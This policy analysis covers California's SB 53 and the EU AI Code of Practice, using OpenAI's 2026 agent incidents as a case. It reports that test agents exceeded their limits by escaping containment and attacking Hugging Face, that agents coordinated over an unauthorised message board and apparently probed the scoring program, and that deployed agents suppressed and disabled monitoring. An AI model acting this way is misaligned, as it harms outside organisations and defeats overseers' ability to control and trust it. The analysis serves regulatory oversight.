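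Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode is not neutral, since the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists it among the sponsors of SB 53. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the policy that the newsletter ailabwatch published before the dispute began, also says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

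Another passage of OpenAI's framework is less clear. Among possible responses to long-range autonomy, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". On its own, this condition covers GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. But it appears in a table row about autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it assumes an autonomous model. Overall, the framework's wording favours the Midas Project because the entry that sets the requirement does not mention autonomy, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

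A second problem with OpenAI's reading is that the company could not reliably measure autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust autonomy tests and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not show that the safeguards were unnecessary, especially as an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had been cautious about the model's cyber capability when the evidence was uncertain, but was not similarly cautious about autonomy.

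The system card also contains evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This does not show that the model can plan and complete an attack alone, but it makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out using substitute tests.

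OpenAI also did not claim to have the disputed safeguards. It had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed a model's actions too late to stop them. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether the framework required the safeguards, which outsiders could argue about using only the public documents.

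The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The two sides still disagreed in late July. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that by then two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, apparently working on their own for days. In the same article, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. The next section covers those incidents and the Attorney General's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI.

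### Why a company might promise less

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had committed to a fairly specific safeguard and then disclosed that its monitoring fell short. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi believed that OpenAI had broken its framework, but noted that the law was in effect punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A rival that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards could have released the same model with the same monitoring without facing such a complaint. The same post argued that avoiding fines of a few million dollars would not be worth delaying the release by even a day, so the embarrassment of having broken a law may deter companies more than the fines.

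On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California and EU requirements. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach and says includes practices that go beyond current law. The newer document copies much of the older one's wording on cyber capability but leaves out the safeguards attached to each level. The table compares the two.

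| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | High: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, among others | Tier 2: "appropriate" mitigations |
| Model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: "appropriate" mitigations, and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
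| Role, as OpenAI describes it | Company policy, which may go beyond the law | Framework for SB 53 |

Companies often keep a legal minimum and a stricter internal policy in separate documents, and California's and the EU's requirements gave OpenAI a reason to write something new, so it did not necessarily write the second document to escape the first. Whatever the motive, if the newer document is the one that OpenAI must follow under SB 53, the state would find it harder to penalise the company for missing a safeguard that appears only in the older one. In a case about GPT-5.3-Codex, the state might also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53 in February. Nolan's February article treated the framework's commitments as binding under California law, while the July article called the framework voluntary.

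Moving a promise to another document does not free a company from it entirely. The ban on false statements covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether it appears in a framework, a system card or a blog post. If OpenAI falsely stated that it was applying the Preparedness Framework's safeguards, the Attorney General could sue. The Frontier Governance Framework also states that the two documents together set out OpenAI's practices, so the state could argue that they should be read together.

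A framework also can't be too vague, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that never explained how the company sets its thresholds would not comply. The Legislature instructed courts to interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes, which might help the state against a company that filled ten headings with generalities. Even then, the company would only have to describe its approach, which need not be strict. Johnston told Nolan that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

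Wording that looks precise can still be disputed. The Critical threshold, repeated in Tier 3, refers to exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". After the July attack, several safety experts thought that OpenAI's models had crossed it, but Johnston told Nolan that the flaws the models exploited might not be severe enough to count. To make its promise checkable, a company would have to list in advance the kinds of flaw that count.

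### What employees can report

Cal OES cannot demand the hypothetical company's logs, but the engineer who ran the ten-attempt test could take the 55% result to the Attorney General. Under SB 53, employees are therefore the main source of evidence that the developer did not select itself. The law bars a frontier developer from retaliating against "covered employees" for certain disclosures and from using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures.

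A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include the engineer, but might not include a colleague who trains the model and sees her results. Contractors also appear to fall outside the definition. OpenAI says testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the safeguards planned for GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53's special protection would cover only those testers who were employees responsible for these risks.

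Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading summary, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In either case, they must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The second ground is more unusual because California's general whistleblower law, as the bill's digest describes it, protects employees who report violations of law. Staff who are not covered employees still have that general protection. For example, one who trains the model could report that the company had lied to Cal OES, but would have less protection for reporting a dangerous plan that was lawful.

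The whistleblower rules also apply to more models than the rest of SB 53. They cover catastrophic risk from any "foundation model", a term for general-purpose AI models that has no compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report that a partly trained model was dangerous, even if its training had not yet used enough compute for it to count as a frontier model.

The special protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or to Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the summaries and might be the first agency an employee thinks of. An employee who wrote to Cal OES would have to rely on the general whistleblower law. Employees can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline.

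Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on any investigation, and share reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not automatically receive it. If the company punishes an employee, she only has to show that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and can award her legal fees if she wins.

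These protections are fairly strong, but they do little against a false summary that the engineer never sees. SB 53 does not require a company to show its summaries to the people whose work they describe, though that would have been an easy way to make lying riskier. A later section covers proposals to widen the protections.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override all of these duties, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

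When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law firm Steptoe noted in its guide to the law, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, that some members of Congress kept introducing bills to pre-empt state regulation of AI, but it considered those bills unlikely to pass at the time.

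A bill of this kind might remove only part of SB 53. The law stops applying only to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, and a severability clause keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes down others. Congress could, for instance, override the duty to publish a framework but keep the whistleblower rules. Employees could then still report a dangerous model to the Attorney General, who could no longer penalise the company for breaking promises that state law had required it to publish.

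## The 2026 AI agent incidents and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code.) The attack was the first major test of SB 53's rules on reporting incidents, and Cal OES concluded that the law had not required a report. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over the attack, but under two older laws.

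### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena explain in an article first published by Lawfare that the company used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests switched off. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company, KQED noted. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

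Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. The public did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

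SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
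- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury conditions exclude some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, that would not count as the first kind of incident unless someone was hurt as a result.

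Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. Cal OES might therefore hear about the most dangerous incidents two weeks after that authority does. The law firm Goodwin's guide, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), instead describes both as reports to Cal OES.

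Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident later. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI's 15 days would have ended on 5 August at the latest, because the company announced its role on 21 July. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have sent Cal OES its own report. SB 53 allows the agency to review reports from the public but does not require it to.

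### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Both of the models involved probably exceed SB 53's compute threshold, so whether the attack was reportable depends on the four definitions.

The first kind of incident requires unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and a resulting injury to a person. Hugging Face mostly hosts models whose weights are already public, and the published accounts do not suggest that the agents took a protected frontier model from it. The complaint alleges that, in a separate incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. If those systems held model weights, that incident might meet the access requirement. But neither incident is known to have hurt anyone, so neither meets the injury requirement.

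Loss of control describes the attack better, since the agents left the environment where OpenAI meant to keep them and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. But this definition also requires death or bodily injury, so an attack by hundreds of agents that injured nobody does not qualify. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if a single agent had disabled a hospital's equipment and injured one patient.

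The conduct also fits the cyberattack clause in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but no reported loss comes near the required 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, so it is hard to say that one has materialised when the harm was small. A lawyer could argue that "harm" from a catastrophic risk has no minimum size of its own, but that definition makes the argument weak.

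The remaining kind of incident, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm. It could matter a great deal in practice because many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, according to congressional testimony described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

A model that escapes from a test environment has subverted a control but has not necessarily deceived anyone. After the attack, OpenAI wrote that agents could now "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Neither phrase clearly describes deception. An agent that changed a log or gave a monitor a false account of its work would be a much clearer example. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models conceal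 their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, but as reported, this allegation is about the models in general, not specifically the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. Suppose the invented company from earlier sections asks a model to hide a file from the company's monitors, to test whether it can. If the model succeeds, the company has nothing to report, because it designed the test to produce that behaviour. If the company instead asks the model only to break into the 40 simulated networks, and the model falsifies its own activity log, the exception should not apply. OpenAI's test was the second kind, because it was designed to measure hacking, not whether the model would deceive OpenAI.

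The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that a model able to attack one company for days without direction might do the same to a hospital network or a power company. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would support that argument. OpenAI could reply that it already knew its models were skilled at hacking, so the attack revealed poor containment rather than a greater risk of mass casualties. SB 53 does not define the baseline for measuring the increase, so a court could accept either argument.

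Based on the published facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack. That conclusion could change if its logs show that the agents deceived its monitors. OpenAI holds those logs and also decides first whether its models' behaviour meets the definition.

Cal OES reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow spoke more than two weeks before outside investigators published their findings, and his quoted remark does not explain how the agency interpreted the deception clause. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report voluntarily, and such a report could have stayed confidential.

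A later disclosure is a stronger candidate for a mandatory report. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Suppressing an alert so that nobody notices a problem is also closer to deception than escaping from a test environment is. OpenAI could still have decided that the behaviour did not materially increase catastrophic risk and not reported it to Cal OES.

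The attack persuaded several people and companies that the law was too narrow. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and an earlier, stricter bill, said Newsom should have chosen the stricter one (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

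### The Attorney General's investigation

Bonta could investigate OpenAI without an incident report. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the investigation covers incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, a coalition of other states, including Iowa, alleged that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm.

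The power to issue this subpoena came from California's Government Code, not SB 53. The code gives the heads of state departments a general power to demand records in an investigation, and they can ask a court to enforce the demand if the recipient refuses. California can therefore compel a company to produce records, which is the second level of checking, even though SB 53 leaves Cal OES at the first. But Bonta can use this power only when he has a reason to investigate, which in this case was a public attack on another company.

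The complaint says OpenAI responded to Attorney General Bonta's subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Those messages described some of the incidents only in general terms. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to.

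About seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. That is a short time for a company to find, review and hand over records from hundreds of agents, so a small first batch of documents would not by itself prove obstruction. If the complaint is accurate, though, the batch was mostly public material, which is harder to explain. Neither the subpoena nor OpenAI's full response is public, so outsiders cannot compare what Bonta asked for with what he received.

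OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had previously disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. An agent that visited a forbidden website and a group of agents that spent days attacking another company could each count as one incident. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. The International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that these were cases reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

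### The lawsuit of 16 November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office's press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

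The complaint alleges that, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of computer code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. One incident involved non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

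The complaint's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and news reports describe one claim under each. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53. The state could still use violations of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on violations of other laws. But Bonta has not presented the case as the first prosecution under SB 53.

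Some of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The Midas Project had accused the company of breaking SB 53 on similar grounds in February.

The older laws may be easier to use. Under SB 53, the state might have to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and OpenAI could answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that the statement was likely to deceive the public. If OpenAI told the public that its experiments ran under constant oversight, and they did not, the state may not need to prove that anyone at the company meant to mislead.

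The older laws also allow remedies beyond a fine. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The fines could be lower than under SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement.

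The public nuisance claim is less conventional. A public nuisance harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory's smoke spreads over a town. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. The number of incidents matters because one attack could look like an accident, while more than 80 losses of control would suggest a continuing danger. OpenAI might respond that it has since fixed the problem, so a court has nothing left to stop.

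OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the behaviour. His first point has some support, since CalMatters reported that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. But similar failures elsewhere would not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or that its statements about them were true. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

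### What each source of information revealed

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own reports the same month. The table compares these reports with the other ways information reached the public.

| Source of information | What the public learned | Who controlled the evidence |
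|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's statement, 16 July | An autonomous agent had attacked its systems | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's announcement and technical report | OpenAI's models were responsible, and what the company said it had changed | OpenAI |
| METR's and Redwood's reports | How the agents behaved and worked together | OpenAI, which gave the investigators access |
| SB 53 incident report | Nothing | OpenAI, if it filed one |
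| Press coverage | Cal OES did not consider the attack reportable | Public officials and the companies |
| Attorney General's investigation and complaint | OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control | OpenAI, subject to a subpoena |

The independent reports most changed how the public understood the attack itself. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Mission Local, by contrast, described the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers. A company could respond to the first problem by changing how it scores tests and to the second by guarding the answers better.

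No California law gave METR or Redwood a right to OpenAI's records. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), OpenAI said it had commissioned and published a separate independent report. Outside researchers who study a company's records closely can still depend on the company to choose which incidents they examine. That may help explain why a detailed investigation of one attack did not reveal that OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control.

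The subpoena helped bring many more incidents to light, but Bonta says OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions about them. Now that he has sued, he can use court procedure to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. OpenAI can object to those demands, and a judge may keep much of the evidence confidential. The European Commission has also asked about the incidents, using powers described in a later section.

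An SB 53 report might have added little to what the public eventually learned about Hugging Face, because it would have been confidential and could have been very short. Cal OES probably learned more from OpenAI's own announcement than it would have from such a report.

A reporting duty would matter more for incidents that outsiders never notice. Hugging Face had security staff who could detect an attack, and it had a reason to announce one. If agents take over a developer's own servers or switch off its monitoring, there may be no outside victim to detect or announce the incident. OpenAI disclosed some incidents of this kind, but another company could decide that similar incidents were not reportable under SB 53's definitions and tell nobody.

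## What developers must send the EU AI Office under the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets out a developer's reporting duties in a few general sentences. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most leading Western developers have signed, gives the details. A developer that follows it sends the AI Office a Model Report on each of its most capable models, with test results, test methods and sample transcripts. California requires nothing as detailed. The Model Report is not due until a model goes on the market, which may be months after the company's own staff began using it.

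### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model and what it found. The description must cover the provider's criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations, according to the text on the website of Prighter, a compliance company.

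For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The risks include those from developing the model, placing it on the market, or using it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

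The provider must also notify the Commission of any model over the compute threshold. If it doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out, as the accounting firm EY (2025) points out.

The Act alone therefore requires a provider to send only the notification and its incident reports, unless it is asked for more. The hypothetical company from earlier sections would have to write up its test on 40 simulated networks but could keep the write-up on file until an official asked for it.

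### The Code's legal standing and who has signed it

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Providers can rely on it until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which it said would give them more predictability and less paperwork (European Commission). However, signing does not guarantee that a company will avoid a fine. The Code's safety and security chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

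In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It named xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list does not show which of the 21 signed that chapter, and several probably had no reason to. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website.

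Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI" (Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 requires a provider that does not follow the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The article does not define "adequate". *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, predicts that the Code will serve as the benchmark for non-signatories too. That seems likely, since officials will have signatories' Model Reports to compare with whatever Meta sends. But only the Code requires a Model Report, so a non-signatory could offer the same information in another form, and could wait for the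 AI Office to ask for most of it.

### The framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Officials should therefore know how the company plans to assess the model before it reaches the market.

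The Code is stricter than SB 53 about thresholds. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and the highest tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The invented company's threshold of 50% on 40 networks would count as measurable, unlike a promise to be careful with "dangerous" models. The framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier and, for every risk with tiers, estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

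The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits. But signatories can publish a summary and send the full text to the AI Office, so the AI Office may have thresholds that the public has not seen.

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for error, including the possibility that its tests missed some of what the model can do. The signatory makes this determination using criteria it wrote, but proceeding with a model that fails them would break the Code even if the signatory reported everything honestly. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

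At least once a year, the company must check whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The review must list any breaches and the reasons for them, which would make it one of the most useful documents a regulator could read. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office the framework and any updates, but not the review, which the Office would have to request.

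### Tests during development and internal use

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, a company only has to run lighter tests at "trigger points", which it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute or a decision to give more staff access. The lighter tests can be automated, and they do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, elicitation or outside evaluation. If their results or a serious incident raise concern, the company must investigate further.

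Under these rules, the hypothetical company could run a quick test on its March snapshot, with one attempt at each network, and let its staff use the model based on the 30% score. It might not do the ten-attempt run until shortly before release. Throughout this time, it may use the model only if the risks are acceptable, but it may have little evidence for that judgement during the months that SB 53's confidential summaries are supposed to cover.

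Other parts of the Code do address internal use. The Code defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else. A signatory's framework must take account of models it is developing or using, and its Model Report must describe the versions in use as well as those on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ. If the signatory's engineers used a stronger version than its customers did, or one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, the report would have to mention it. The "insider threats" that signatories must guard against include AI models that try to copy their own weights or commit sabotage. The next section discusses the dispute over whether any of this applies to a model that never goes on sale.

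Unlike SB 53, the Code explicitly lists the ability to automate AI research and development, alongside the ability to self-improve, among 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. Its description of loss of control also covers a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A company that follows the Code therefore has to consider automation when it identifies risks, but automation is not itself one of the four specified risks. The company has to set measurable tiers for loss of control, and could base them on how well a model evades monitoring without measuring how much AI research the model does.

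The Model Report covers automation more directly. The company must describe how it has used the model, and expects to use it, in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Neither requirement calls for a figure, so a company could write that its engineers use the model for coding without saying whether it writes 5% or 80% of the code.

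### What a Model Report contains

The company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the invented company argues that its model poses no serious cyber risk because it cannot break into well-defended networks, it must add that this argument would no longer hold if, for example, a new set of tools raised the model's score above 50%. Officials can hold the company to that statement later, even if they never see the model. The report also explains how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

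The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human performance where applicable. These details should reveal most of the choices behind a score. If the company reported a score of 30%, for example, it would have to explain that each network got a single attempt.

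The company would also have trouble defending the single attempt. The Code requires elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could manage, and a criminal would not give up after one failure. The company should therefore have run the test with ten attempts and reported the 55% result. A company that ran only the single-attempt test would breach the Code, and its report would contain evidence of the breach.

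The company must attach at least five random transcripts of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. If an evaluation consists of ten attempts at each of 40 networks, and the model tampered with its activity log in ten of those 400 runs, five random transcripts would include at least one of the ten only about 12% of the time. A hundred transcripts would include one about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. The company must also volunteer any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it can do this only if someone there notices the tampering. The company draws the random samples itself, and the AI Office cannot tell from five transcripts whether the draw was fair.

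Other parts of the report describe the model's general architecture, its safeguards and their limits, and how the company protects the model's weights. The company must include its model specification, which describes how it wants the model to behave. One of the criteria GovAI's brief proposes for judging these specifications is that they include the system prompts (standing instructions) of every product the company builds on the model. The company must also report developments that could make existing safeguards less effective. One of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, has become harder for people to read.

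### When the report is due and when it must change

The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It does not have to wait for a reply, so officials might open the report on the day customers start using the model. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to, and smaller companies may give less detail.

A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its justification for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk. The interim report does not need to contain the evaluation results, so the AI Office could have the company's argument that a model is safe for about three weeks before it receives the supporting test results.

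The company must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a near miss or further training that changes what the model can do. It must finish the new assessment and the update before putting a changed model on the market. If the change stays inside the company, the Code requires only that the update be made within "a reasonable amount of time". The company must also produce a new report every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model is less than a month from release, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

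### Independent external evaluators

For the full assessment before release, the company must have both its own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the company, financially or otherwise, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company picks the evaluator, but must explain its choice in the Model Report and attach any report the evaluator has produced, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

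The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also need enough computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An outside team with that much access could run the test on the 40 networks with ten attempts at each, or build 40 new ones. The company must also tell the AI Office what access the evaluators had, or arrange for them to report it directly. Direct reporting is better for the AI Office because an evaluator that got two days and a heavily restricted model has less reason than the company to hide it.

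Under one of two exceptions, the company can do without outsiders if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. This means that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no new risk scenarios and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability are allowed if they add no material risk. The reference model must have already been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. A company's new flagship should not qualify, because it normally outperforms its predecessors.

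The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can then release the model without an outside evaluation, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account and explains itself in the report. Few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so this exception could apply fairly often. Qualified evaluators might also not apply if a company offers little money or unattractive terms.

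After release, a signatory must keep giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access covers the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, but not a stronger version that only staff use. The signatory cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it ordinarily cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

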